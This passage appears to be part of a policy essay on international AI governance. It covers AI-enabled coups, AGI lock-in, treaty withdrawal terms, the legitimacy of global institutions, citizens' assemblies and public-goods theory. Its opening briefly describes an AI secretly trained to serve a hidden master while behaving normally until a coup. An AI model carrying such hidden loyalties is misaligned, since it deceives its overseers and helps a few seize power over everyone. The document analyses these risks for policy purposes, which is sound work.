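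Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could have AI systems built to obey him personally and deploy them in the army. A developer could secretly train a system to serve someone else, so that it behaved normally until the day of the coup. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and have the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers. Any of these could threaten an established democracy, because the plotters would no longer need to win over many people.

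In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman had earlier considered how long such a regime could last. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. A regime with AGI could write down its goals in detail and store many digital copies, using error correction to repair any damaged ones. It could also store copies of AI systems that understood those goals. If later systems began to interpret the goals differently, the regime could compare them with the originals and replace them. AI police and soldiers would enforce its rules, and it would never need a new leader.

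Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that it is technically possible for an institution with unchallenged military and economic power to pursue the same goals for millions of years, though they don't say this is likely. Such an institution would solve Caplan's succession problem without brain scans or longer-lived leaders.

The conclusion holds only if people learn to make AI pursue exactly the goals they choose, even when it is more capable than they are. Nobody can do this reliably yet. If it remains impossible, a dictator who handed power to AI might lose control of the regime, but that would not necessarily free anyone else.

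A permanent institution can do great harm without being cruel. If the great powers of 1800 had been able to make their values permanent, most of them would have made slavery permanent. Well-meaning governments could make a similar mistake today without knowing it. The technology that locks in such mistakes could also permanently protect free speech or a ban on biological weapons, so lasting power is dangerous mainly when nobody can correct its errors.

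### Tyranny without a global institution

Defenders of global institutions can find their best reply in the same research, which describes how people could seize or entrench power without a world government. The plotters in *AI-Enabled Coups* are heads of state, military commanders and company executives. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a regime that hoped to last indefinitely could begin by conquering other countries or taking over a single great power. It would then have to eliminate foreign competition and internal resistance, which new technology might soon make achievable.

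In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger was what it might become. Bostrom also suggested that one country could use a breakthrough in AI to subdue the others. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would let rivals copy the breakthrough too quickly.

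That reply looks weaker now. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese AI models have been about seven months behind American ones. A seven-month lead would not normally be enough to conquer the world, but it could be a very large advantage if AI systems began to improve themselves much faster than people can improve them.

An international institution could reduce this danger by checking AI systems for hidden loyalties and making sure that no country had capabilities far beyond everyone else's. But this goal conflicts with preventing extinction, because confining the most dangerous AI to a few monitored projects makes it easier to stop a reckless developer but also leaves a would-be dictator with only a few projects to capture.

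### Weighing extinction against tyranny

Suppose a proposed authority would reduce the probability of extinction by *r* and increase the probability of a permanent tyranny by *t*. The tyranny would destroy a share *L* of the value humanity's future would otherwise have. If a free future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the authority adds *r* to the expected value of the future and subtracts *tL*. Leaving aside its other effects, it is worth having if *r* > *tL*.

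The numbers below are invented for illustration. In this example, the authority reduces the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points, and a tyranny would destroy 80 per cent of the future's value.

| Added chance of tyranny (*t*) | Gain (*r*) | Loss (*t* × 0.8) | Is the authority worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0 points | 1.6 points | Yes |
| 2.5% | 2.0 points | 2.0 points | Makes no difference |
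| 3% | 2.0 points | 2.4 points | No |

Changing *t* by one percentage point reverses the answer, and nobody can estimate the chance of a permanent world tyranny that precisely. Caplan's guesses vary by a factor of 250 depending on what he assumes.

People also disagree about *L*. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would make *L* greater than 1. But a tyranny that ended after a thousand years might mean losing only a small part of a future lasting millions of years. Caplan's 25 per cent estimate is for a tyranny lasting a thousand years or more, so it overstates *t* if some of those tyrannies would eventually end.

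An authority that became tyrannical might also stop providing the protection that justified it. Caplan notes that officials in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Such states can be very effective against dangers they take seriously, as when Stalin quickly built an atomic bomb. A world tyranny might therefore be good at suppressing a known technology but bad at noticing a new threat.

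Tyranny is possible without the authority too, so *t* has to be the net change in the chance of tyranny. Suppose the authority in the last row of the table has a 3 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny but removes a 2 per cent chance that one country or company would impose one. Then *t* is 1 per cent, the loss is 0.8 points, and the authority is worth having after all.

By this formula, a modest institution is easier to justify than a world government. If an inspectorate without soldiers adds a 0.1 per cent chance of tyranny, it needs to reduce the risk of extinction by only 0.08 percentage points to be justified. Caplan himself says that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. But he adds that many problems that once seemed intolerable turned out to be less bad than the attempts to solve them.

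### Limiting what the authority can do

Designers of an international authority can try to lower *t*, for example by dividing its powers so that no single official or body can act alone. Deudney's proposal for nuclear weapons does this without creating a central government.

Dividing power protects against abuse because people in one branch can refuse to help those in another. AI could weaken this protection. If the authority's inspectors, judges and police all relied on AI from the same developer, someone who had secretly made it loyal to them could influence every branch at once. To reduce this risk, the branches would need different suppliers, and experts from several countries would have to examine the systems. These safeguards would slow the authority down in an emergency, because more bodies would have to agree and any of them could refuse.

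Another way to limit the authority's power is to give it a narrow mandate, but Caplan doubts the mandate would stay narrow. He imagines a global environmental agency. Environmental policy affects so much of the economy that an agency able to achieve its goals would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, and might then grow into a political union. The European Economic Community did become the European Union, though its members agreed to each step and one later left.

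Whether a global AI authority could entrench its power would probably depend more on what it owned than on its charter. An inspectorate that exceeded its mandate would still need governments to carry out its orders, while a joint project that controlled the world's most capable AI might not. Finke warns that a global AI project could become powerful compared with any single member, and thinks this would make governments reluctant to create one.

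Powers can also expire after a fixed term, but how well this restrains an authority depends largely on who can renew them. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president extends it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have extended it for more than four decades. The expiry date is a weak check because the president who holds the emergency powers also decides whether to keep them.

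### How a treaty on AI should end

Finke looked at how nine arms-control and environmental agreements handle their own ending. None of them sets out what would have to happen for its work to be finished. They mostly specify how a member can leave before then, and the record is mixed:

| Agreement | Terms for ending or leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | No end date, but a party could leave if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests | The United States left in 2002 |
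| NPT | Similar grounds for leaving | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and many members still dispute it |
| New START, on American and Russian nuclear arsenals | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | The parties extended it once, Russia suspended its participation, and it has now expired |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Twelve months' notice, and no member at war can leave until the war ends | Nobody has left, but no nuclear-armed state has joined |
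| Paris Agreement on climate change | One year's notice, after the first three years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | One year's notice, after the first four years | Nobody has left |

The table shows that powerful states have used their right to leave when an agreement no longer suited them. Exit clauses do not explain all of these results, however. The Montreal and Paris agreements have similar clauses, yet only Paris has lost a member. Nuclear-armed states stay out of the prohibition treaty mainly because they would have to give up their weapons.

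Finke recommends a limit on the computing power used to train AI, agreed between China and the members of NATO. It would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering runaway AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The treaty's members would have to accept the conditions before they took effect. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the treaty for two more or let it end. This is a better safeguard than the American emergency law, because the organisation could not renew its own powers.

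A member could also leave because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose this period for the case in which a country outside the treaty buys enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice immediately would be free to respond by the time the outsider had finished. The notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

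These terms protect members well against an authority that goes wrong. Members could leave within months, and the authority would close after five years unless they renewed it. But the terms also weaken the restraint on AI. A government that wanted to race could give notice, build a data centre during the four months and start a huge training run soon afterwards. The others would have little time to change its mind and might start preparing runs of their own. Finke also warns that developers who expected the treaty to lapse would spend its last years preparing to expand and lobbying governments against renewal. After five years the limits could end because the members disagreed, even if AI was no safer.

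The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require a government to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing. This would allow the other members more time to respond, but it would also bind the government for a year to a body that it might believe had become dangerous.

Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Under the general law of treaties, members usually can't leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. Finke's main precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships with some success. But any party could end that treaty after a minimum term by giving two years' notice, and Japan did. It is therefore a poor precedent for a treaty that nobody can ever leave, though it does support barring withdrawal for a fixed period.

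Finke's exception is also awkward because a treaty that included every capable country would have no outside rival in AI, and Caplan and Somin would most want members to be able to withdraw when no such rival exists.

A written right to leave is of little use if the authority is strong enough to ignore it. The Soviet constitution gave every republic the right to leave the union, but this meant little until the central government was falling apart. Members that kept enough chips and weapons could make an AI authority respect their right to leave. But it would also be much harder to stop any of them from building the technology that the authority existed to prevent.

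## Who would have the right to make rules for everyone

Even if an international AI agency prevented disasters, kept to its mandate and never became a tyranny, people in Kenya or Peru could still ask why they should obey it. They did not elect its officials, and their governments may have had little part in writing its rules. Good results would not give the agency the right to make rules for them, just as investing a neighbour's money well would not give someone the right to take over the neighbour's bank account.

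### The right to rule, and the belief in it

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the standard account of this problem, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish two meanings of "legitimate". An institution is legitimate in the moral sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. Propaganda and lies can lead people to accept an institution that lacks this right or reject one that has it.

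Ruling here means making rules and attaching penalties to breaking them or benefits to keeping them. If an institution has the right to do this, people have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they dislike a particular rule. A club member who agreed to follow the rules has such a reason, even for a rule she thinks is silly. An AI agency would need this right because governments will disagree about where to set a limit on training, and a limit that each country obeys only when it agrees would restrain nobody.

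An institution can also be legitimate without being fully just. People disagree about what justice demands, and they need working institutions to make progress towards it, so refusing to support any institution that falls short would be self-defeating.

Buchanan and Keohane reject the obvious test, whether states have consented, because many governments abuse their own people and have no right to speak for them. If every state had to agree, any tyranny could veto a useful institution. The consent of democracies counts for more, but it isn't enough either. Staying out of the World Trade Organization (WTO) would hurt a small democracy so much that its consent is not very free. Democratic governments also answer to their own voters and not to the foreigners their decisions affect.

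### Could the world vote?

The remaining option is to make the institutions themselves democratic. In *Can international organizations be democratic?*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1999) concluded that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". He judged democracy by how far ordinary people control what a government decides. Voters struggle to control even their own country's foreign policy, which leaders often negotiate in private and few people follow closely. An international body puts another layer of officials between voters and decisions. Dahl thought such bodies might still be worth having, but he wanted their supporters to count the loss of democracy as a drawback.

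Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik (2009), in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism*, reply that critics like Dahl identify democracy too closely with participation. Democracies also try to protect minorities, resist special interests and test policies against evidence, and to do this they give courts and central banks considerable independence. International bodies can sometimes serve the same purposes. For example, a national regulator might give way to an AI company that employs many voters and pays for election campaigns, while an international agency might find the company easier to resist. But the company could also lobby the agency, and fewer journalists would be watching.

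The comparison with central banks is also limited, because a national parliament can rewrite the law that governs its central bank, but there is no world parliament to rewrite an AI agency's charter. Keohane and colleagues show that an international body can be good for democracy, but Dahl could still be right that such a body can't itself be democratic.

### A standard that does not need a world electorate

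Buchanan and Keohane agree that global democracy is out of reach for now, since the world has no common electorate and no shared public debate. They propose a different standard, with three parts:

1. Democracies that respect their citizens' rights must continue to consent to the institution. A few may refuse. A democracy waging an unjust war could hardly make a body illegitimate by objecting to its restraint.
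2. The institution must not persist in violating basic human rights. It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and it must broadly keep to its own procedures and goals.
3. It must give outsiders the information they need to check all this, and let them challenge its aims and the choice of whom it answers to.

The test of benefit is stricter than the one Vision of Earth uses, because it also compares an institution with other possible institutions.

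The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme is an example of procedural failure. In the 1990s the UN let Iraq sell oil under supervision to pay for food while sanctions were in force. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's government, and investigators accused the UN's own overseers of not following the prescribed checks.

The third requirement goes further than a general demand for accountability. The World Bank has long been highly accountable to its largest donors, but not to the people its loans affect. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether an institution is doing its job, because they know much less than its staff. Buchanan and Keohane suggest treating an institution's secrecy as evidence against it, just as a buyer can reasonably assume that something is wrong with a used car if the dealer won't let a mechanic look at it.

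### Testing one AI agency

In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Advanced chips would record how much computing power a training run used, and the agency would check the records. The agency would look more closely if a company's computing did not match what it had declared. A country or company that kept breaking the rules would lose its certificate, and the agency could then refer the case to other states for penalties such as export controls.

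| Requirement | What Gomes proposes | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing consent of democracies | Many states negotiate the rules, which lapse unless renewed | Countries that refused might lose access to advanced chips |
| Respect for basic rights | Several parties must sign before anyone can restrict a chip | Governments could still use the controls against critics or commercial rivals |
| Benefit compared with alternatives | One standard replaces many conflicting national ones | Older chips would escape the checks for years |
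| Keeping to its own rules | A tamper-evident log records every enforcement action | States would impose the penalties and might spare their friends |
| Openness to challenge | Campaign groups get seats, access to the logs and a right of appeal | Outsiders would see proofs about training runs, but not the runs |

The plan does best on openness, but even there it leaves outsiders with little to examine. A chip could prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing anything else about the model. This secrecy might persuade companies and armies to accept the checks, but an engineer in Nairobi who suspected cheating would have to trust the chip. Independent audits and open technical standards, both of which Gomes wants, would help.

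The benefit is harder to judge because nobody has shown that this kind of proof works on the largest training runs. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues might reduce the danger more, since it would ban such runs outright. But it would do much worse on openness and consent, because only the United States and China would sit on its council at first. People who think extinction is close will probably prefer the Scher treaty, but those who doubt this will see two powerful countries giving orders to the rest.

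### Unequal members

Countries outside the leading powers have heard this kind of proposal before. India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets only the five early nuclear powers keep their weapons. In 1998, after India tested several bombs, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its government, defended the tests in an essay called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". Whether or not the treaty has made the world safer, it rewards the countries that built nuclear weapons early.

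A cap on AI training could divide countries in a similar way. Under the Scher treaty, American and Chinese companies could keep using models already above the limit, while a country that had not built one could never legally catch up. Gomes recalls that the NPT offered the non-nuclear states something in return. A fair AI treaty would presumably need to offer something comparable, such as guaranteed access to the existing models.

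Critics also commonly object to the makeup of the Security Council. Africa has 54 of the UN's 193 members but no permanent seat. The Council grew from eleven members to fifteen in 1965, but all four new seats were temporary. Adding a permanent member would require the approval of two-thirds of UN members, including all five that hold a veto. Any AI agency that relied on the Council to punish violations, as the IAEA does, would be open to the same objection.

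Buchanan and Keohane partly defend unequal institutions on the grounds that weak states generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than from powerful states dominating them. A small country may therefore do better with a minor voice in an AI agency than with no voice in a private deal between Washington and Beijing. This gives it a reason to join the agency, even though the agency would still be unfair.

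Many countries have had no say in international efforts to govern AI. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, found that seven rich countries had joined all seven of the international AI initiatives it examined outside the UN, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none.

The advisory body's work has since led to the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as Hickok and colleagues describe. At the first Dialogue, in July 2026, Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI and a network to help countries build skills. Many of the founding members of China's new AI organisation are poorer countries. Most governments can now join an international discussion of AI, but few signed the 2026 statements that came closest to proposing rules for dangerous models.

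Controls built into chips could produce another kind of inequality. According to figures Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15 per cent, and only 30 countries host public cloud centres with the right kind of chips. Most other countries depend on models that somebody else trained. If chips needed a licence that had to be renewed, the issuer could slow down a hospital in Ghana or a university in Bolivia. Gomes warns that poorer countries could end up with a system they "can use but cannot govern".

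His remedy is for regional bodies, under organisations such as the African Union or Mercosur, to check the chips and settle disputes. This would keep foreign inspectors out of sensitive places. But it would give Ghana little power unless the African body also had a say in changing the rules and held one of the signatures needed to switch a chip off.

### Who decides what counts as existential

Another version of the objection concerns who identifies the danger. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who have both worked on existential risk, argue that a small and unusual group has defined it for everyone. They call the group's outlook the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs: that people should use technology to become something better than human, that the best future contains the greatest total wellbeing, and that an action's effects on the distant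 future can matter most of all.

These beliefs affect what the group counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's early definition of existential catastrophe includes any future in which humanity never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature it could achieve. A billion years of peaceful and equal life without major new technology would therefore belong in the same category as extinction. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. Fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Most people in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors provide much of the funding.

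They worry more about the remedies. Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world describes "freedom tags", devices with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear so that officials could prevent a catastrophic attack. Cremer and Kemp point out that governments have often used emergencies to take powers they later kept. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments could use more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster.

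These scholars do not govern anyone, but Cremer and Kemp say the scholars' ideas have already reached a UN Secretary-General's report and a British prime minister's speeches. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative group can still be right, but say that relying on one group's values is risky when nobody knows which values are correct.

A better reply is that hardly anyone needs unusual values to oppose human extinction. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the eight billion people alive now, and Cremer and Kemp agree that most moral views would condemn it. Their objection therefore barely weakens the case for preventing extinction. It is much stronger against treating slower technological progress as a disaster, or against ranking a tiny reduction in extinction risk above saving a billion living people.

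They are also somewhat unfair to Bostrom, who described what a vulnerable world would require and left open whether ours is one. But a government looking for an excuse might ignore that uncertainty, and his paper does list worldwide surveillance under its policy implications.

Part of Cremer and Kemp's criticism is out of date. They complain that people who study existential risk rarely ask how to stop dangerous technology, which Scher and colleagues now do. But halting AI may also require sweeping powers, so anyone who prefers a halt to the surveillance Bostrom describes still has to say who would hold them.

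Cremer and Kemp want ordinary people to approve policies of this kind, preferably after deliberating about them. They support this with a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of the best individual ones. Critics have disputed how far that result applies to real politics. A simpler and more convincing argument is that people who will bear a risk should have some say in whether to take it.

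### Choosing people by lottery

A citizens' assembly is one way to give the public a say in the rules. Organisers choose members by lottery, adjust the selection so that it resembles the population, and pay for experts to brief the members. An Irish assembly recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year.

Several groups want global citizens' assemblies. Fortune (2023) published an early plan for the UN to commission an assembly on AI, which a governing body balanced between rich and poor countries would help run. Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* reports that a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly has since launched alongside a UN summit in New York. A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants assemblies to feed into the UN's Global Dialogue, and in July 2026 it sent recommendations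 for the next Dialogue.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, propose a more ambitious job for such an assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They note that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said in September that they wanted to slow down, but did not trust their rivals to do the same. The American and Chinese governments have the same problem with each other. Landemore and Tang compare this to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag by working together, but if one leaves to chase a hare, the others go hungry.

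Suppose each of two countries gets 10 if both slow down, nothing if it slows down alone, and 6 if it races, whatever the other does. A country should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 60 per cent likely to do the same. Good enough evidence that its rival will slow down is therefore sufficient, without a world government to force it. Landemore and Tang think this evidence has to come from a witness everyone trusts. Evaluators hired by the companies can't fill that role, but an assembly independent of companies and governments might.

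The argument fails if a country would rather win than slow down together. If racing against a rival that had slowed down were worth 12 instead of 6, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and no witness could change that. President Trump seems to have this preference. He told reporters in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins," as quoted in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026).

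An assembly would also need inspectors to tell it what was happening in data centres. *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* (2026) suggests that an assembly would be better suited to judging how much risk society should accept and for what purpose. Members can take their time over that question, and specialists have no special authority to answer it.

Choosing a representative assembly by lottery is harder for the world than for Ireland. In a global assembly of 1,000 people, each member would stand for about eight million others, so a country with Denmark's population might have no members. India and China together would have about 350. The Chinese members might reasonably fear punishment for criticising their government, which would make the assembly less independent than it looked.

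Governments can also ignore an assembly's conclusions. The 100 members of a Global Assembly on climate change presented a declaration at the 2021 UN climate conference in Glasgow, but no delegation had to act on it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy relies too much on lotteries and deliberation and neglects lasting publics. A trade union or party can keep pressing a government for years after most assemblies would have disbanded.

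### What people say in surveys

Surveys reach many more people than assemblies do, though they measure only whether people would accept an institution. A 2017 poll for the Global Challenges Foundation asked more than 8,000 people in eight countries, including the United States, China and India, about a new global organisation with the power to enforce its decisions on global risks. About 70 per cent thought it might be time to create one. Support fell to nearly 60 per cent when people were asked whether their own country should give up some sovereignty for it.

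Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli (2024) ran a survey experiment on world government in 17 countries, varying how they described it to respondents. People supported it more when it was described as democratic or as dealing only with global problems such as climate change. Americans stood out for their opposition, which is a problem because few global institutions have worked without American support.

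For a 2025 report, researchers at the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries about AI. About 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation. When asked what form it should take, 76 per cent wanted international laws and 69 per cent wanted regulation by national governments. Respondents could choose both, so many presumably saw the two as compatible.

None of these surveys included a question about accepting a particular AI agency that could overrule the respondent's own government. Answers on this subject also depend a great deal on wording. Hendrix compared five American polls from 2026 that each put the question differently, and the share of adults who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55 to 77 per cent. The surveys are evidence against the claim that people everywhere reject international authority, but they are much weaker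 evidence of how people would react if an agency closed a data centre in their own town.

### Can urgency excuse weak representation?

A representative process takes years, and some people think humanity doesn't have that long. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore (2026) therefore proposes starting with the fastest method available. Companies would use their chatbots, several of which have around a billion users, to ask people what AI should and should never do. A draft "constitution" could be ready within months. People would then improve it in online discussions with one another. Local and national assemblies would follow, and then a global assembly convened by the UN. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the result would carry moral weight, but no court could enforce it.

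The first stage has serious faults. It would leave out people who don't use chatbots, and the companies would be consulting the public about their own products. Landemore also cites a comparison of 25 AI models with surveys from 88 countries, which found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. A model asked to summarise the world's opinions might therefore distort them.

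She admits that the first draft would have "limited legitimacy", but points out that later generations corrected the early democratic constitutions, which men wrote without women. But American women waited more than 130 years after the Constitution for a nationwide right to vote, and if a mistake about AI proved fatal, no later generation could correct it.

Buchanan and Keohane allow an exception for emergencies. An institution that fails part of their test may still be legitimate if no better one is feasible, having none would be "sufficiently grim", and it is able and willing to correct the failure. A small AI council could plausibly meet the first two conditions if extinction were a real and near danger, though its founders would have an interest in exaggerating both the danger and the lack of alternatives.

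The will to correct the fault is the hardest condition to guarantee. In 1945 many smaller countries objected to the Security Council veto, and the great powers made clear that without it there would be no United Nations. As a concession, the Charter required the General Assembly to consider calling a review conference if none had met within ten years. In 1955 the Assembly agreed to hold one at a suitable time, but the conference has never met. The five permanent members could have blocked any amendment it proposed.

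An AI council founded in a hurry could have powers that end on a fixed date unless a much wider group of countries votes to renew them, so that the founders could not keep their position by doing nothing. But the United States and China might refuse to join on those terms, and the other countries would then have to decide whether an unfair council was better than none.

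## Which dangers require every country to act

A council run by two great powers would leave most of the world without a say, but an agreement between the two could still remove a danger that only they can cause. If any country can cause the danger, every government has to take part in preventing it, and the case for a worldwide institution is much stronger.

Economists treat protection from a global disaster as a public good because it benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. Each country therefore has a reason to free-ride by leaving the cost to others. How much harm this does depends on how countries' efforts combine.

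### Largest effort, total effort, smallest effort

Economists had traditionally assumed that efforts simply add up. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. Suppose that *n* countries make efforts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and that *S* is the safety they all get as a result:

| Rule | Formula | Safety if three countries make efforts of 8, 5 and 1 | Safety if the third country raises its effort to 2 |
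|---|---|---|---|
| Best shot | *S* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | 8 | 8 |
| Summation | *S* = *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ | 14 | 15 |
| Weakest link | *S* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | 1 | 2 |

Under the best-shot rule, the second and third countries could have done nothing and everyone would have been just as safe. The first country wasted most of its effort under the weakest-link rule. A sea wall with several owners follows that rule, because the water comes in over the lowest stretch.

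Many real problems fall between these rules. In a 1985 correction to his paper, Hirshleifer gave a more flexible formula that ranks the efforts from smallest to largest and gives each a weight: *S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ. This is ordinary summation if every weight is 1, and the weakest-link rule if the smallest effort has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. Weights that fall gradually describe a problem in which a country that does little causes a lot of harm, but others can partly make up for it.

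Hirshleifer found that people undersupply a weakest-link good, which needs everybody's help, less than a good that depends on the sum of their contributions. An owner who neglects his stretch of the sea wall floods himself, and his neighbours can't save him by building theirs higher. People undersupply a best-shot good the most, because one good effort is enough and everyone can hope that somebody else will make it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this on people who contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed the theory.

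However, an owner may be unable to afford to maintain his part of the wall, or may want his neighbours to drown. Weakest-link problems are dangerous mainly because one government may likewise be too poor, too disorganised or too hostile to do its part.

### When states act without being compelled

Vision of Earth's *Cooperate or perish* applies these categories to existential risks, citing Hirshleifer and the economist Scott Barrett's 2005 article "The Problem of Averting Global Catastrophe". In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett explains in detail when states supply such goods.

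Suppose a project either succeeds or fails. If one country would gain more from it than the whole project costs, that country has a reason to pay for all of it, and Barrett expects that somebody will probably carry it out. If no single country would gain that much but all of them together would, they have to share the cost, as European governments did when they founded CERN.

In *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, published in Resources, Barrett imagines astronomers discovering an asteroid that will hit the Earth in 25 years and almost certainly kill everyone. He is confident that governments would find the money to deflect it and thinks a single country would do so alone if necessary.

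The eradication of smallpox is a reason to be less confident. According to the estimates in Barrett's chapter, the campaign cost about $100 million in outside help, and eradication has saved the United States alone about $150 million a year, mostly because Americans no longer need the vaccine. The United States could have paid for all the outside help and recovered its money within a year. But governments gave little beyond what the World Health Assembly required, and the campaign nearly failed. In a review of one of Barrett's books, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009) similarly argues that leaders prefer to let another capable country pay, even when paying would be worthwhile. An approaching asteroid would presumably frighten them more than a disease that rich countries had already eliminated at home.

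Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, since the virus could spread again from any country that still had it. But the last country with the disease had a strong incentive to eliminate it, because then it could stop vaccinating too. Poor countries mostly needed money and help, so nobody had to force them to join. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and Barrett doubts that the world could have eradicated smallpox after that.

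Barrett considers climate change the hardest of these problems, although it follows the summation rule and doesn't require every country to act. A country benefits from other countries' emission cuts whether or not it makes its own, so it may prefer to keep polluting even if everyone else stops. A treaty therefore has to punish cheating or reward compliance.

Vision of Earth ranks dangers by difficulty, which it measures by the number of countries that must cooperate. But difficulty depends at least as much on what each country wants. Two hundred countries that all want to get rid of a disease may find it easier to cooperate than two rivals that would each like to cheat.

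### The odds of everyone complying

The number of countries still matters, because the more that have to comply, the less likely it is that all of them will, even if each is very reliable. Suppose that each of 193 states independently has a 99 per cent chance of complying with an agreement. The chance that they all comply is 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14 per cent. If only three states have to comply, the chance is 0.99³, or about 97 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance that all 193 comply, each would have to be about 99.95 per cent reliable.

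A best-shot problem needs only one state to succeed, so more attempts raise the chance of solving it. If five states each try to deflect an asteroid and each has an independent 70 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.3⁵, or about 99.8 per cent.

In reality, governments copy each other and respond to the same pressures, so their choices are not independent and they are more likely to all comply. If they always behaved alike, the chance of this would be 99 per cent instead of 14. Extra attempts to deflect an asteroid also help less when they are not independent. If the only possible causes of failure were ones that all five states shared, such as a faulty rocket design or a wrong estimate of the asteroid's orbit, the chance of success would still be only 70 per cent.

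The chance of a violation also grows the longer an agreement lasts. If the 99 per cent is each state's chance of complying in any one year, and the years are also independent of each other, the chance that three states all comply is 74 per cent over ten years and 55 per cent over twenty. Even a small agreement may therefore need inspections and a way to deal with violations if it has to last for decades.

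### Breadth and depth

A treaty can be easy to sign because it requires very little. Vision of Earth's *The cooperation possibility frontier* tries to account for this with a graph. The horizontal axis is breadth, the share of countries that have to take part, from one country to all of them. The vertical axis is depth, which is mainly how much independence each country gives up but also includes money, delay and inconvenience.

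The writers place several problems on the graph:

- **Asteroid defence** is at the lower left, because one country with a space programme could provide it without giving up any significant sovereignty.
- **Protecting the ozone layer** needed almost every country but asked little of each, so it is broad and shallow.
- **Preventing war between great powers** needs a significant number of countries to cooperate rather deeply. The writers put the creation of the United Nations in the same group.
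- **A sovereign world government** would need the most of both, since no country could overrule it.

Each additional country makes agreement harder, so a proposal that every country has to accept must usually ask for less. This limit can be drawn as a curve that slopes down from the upper left to the lower right. Problems below the curve might be solvable at a given time, while those above it are not. On this view, the curve has moved outwards since the mid-twentieth century, so countries can now solve problems they couldn't solve then.

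The curve is only an illustration. The paper calls its curves "illustrated estimations", and there is no unit for measuring depth. The paper also raises the question of whether a single curve can describe every subject. It probably can't, because a government that readily gives up refrigerator chemicals may refuse to give up missiles. The graph also leaves out the danger that one country will gain by cheating, which is governments' main worry about arms control and AI.

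It is useful to compare institutions by how much they demand of their members as well as by how many countries join. A treaty with 193 members and no inspectors may demand less than an agreement between two countries that open their military laboratories to each other. People who argue about whether an institution should be "global" often discuss only the number of members.

### Asteroids

Asteroid defence is the standard example of a best-shot problem. But someone could use the same technology to cause an impact. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro examined this danger in detail in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994).

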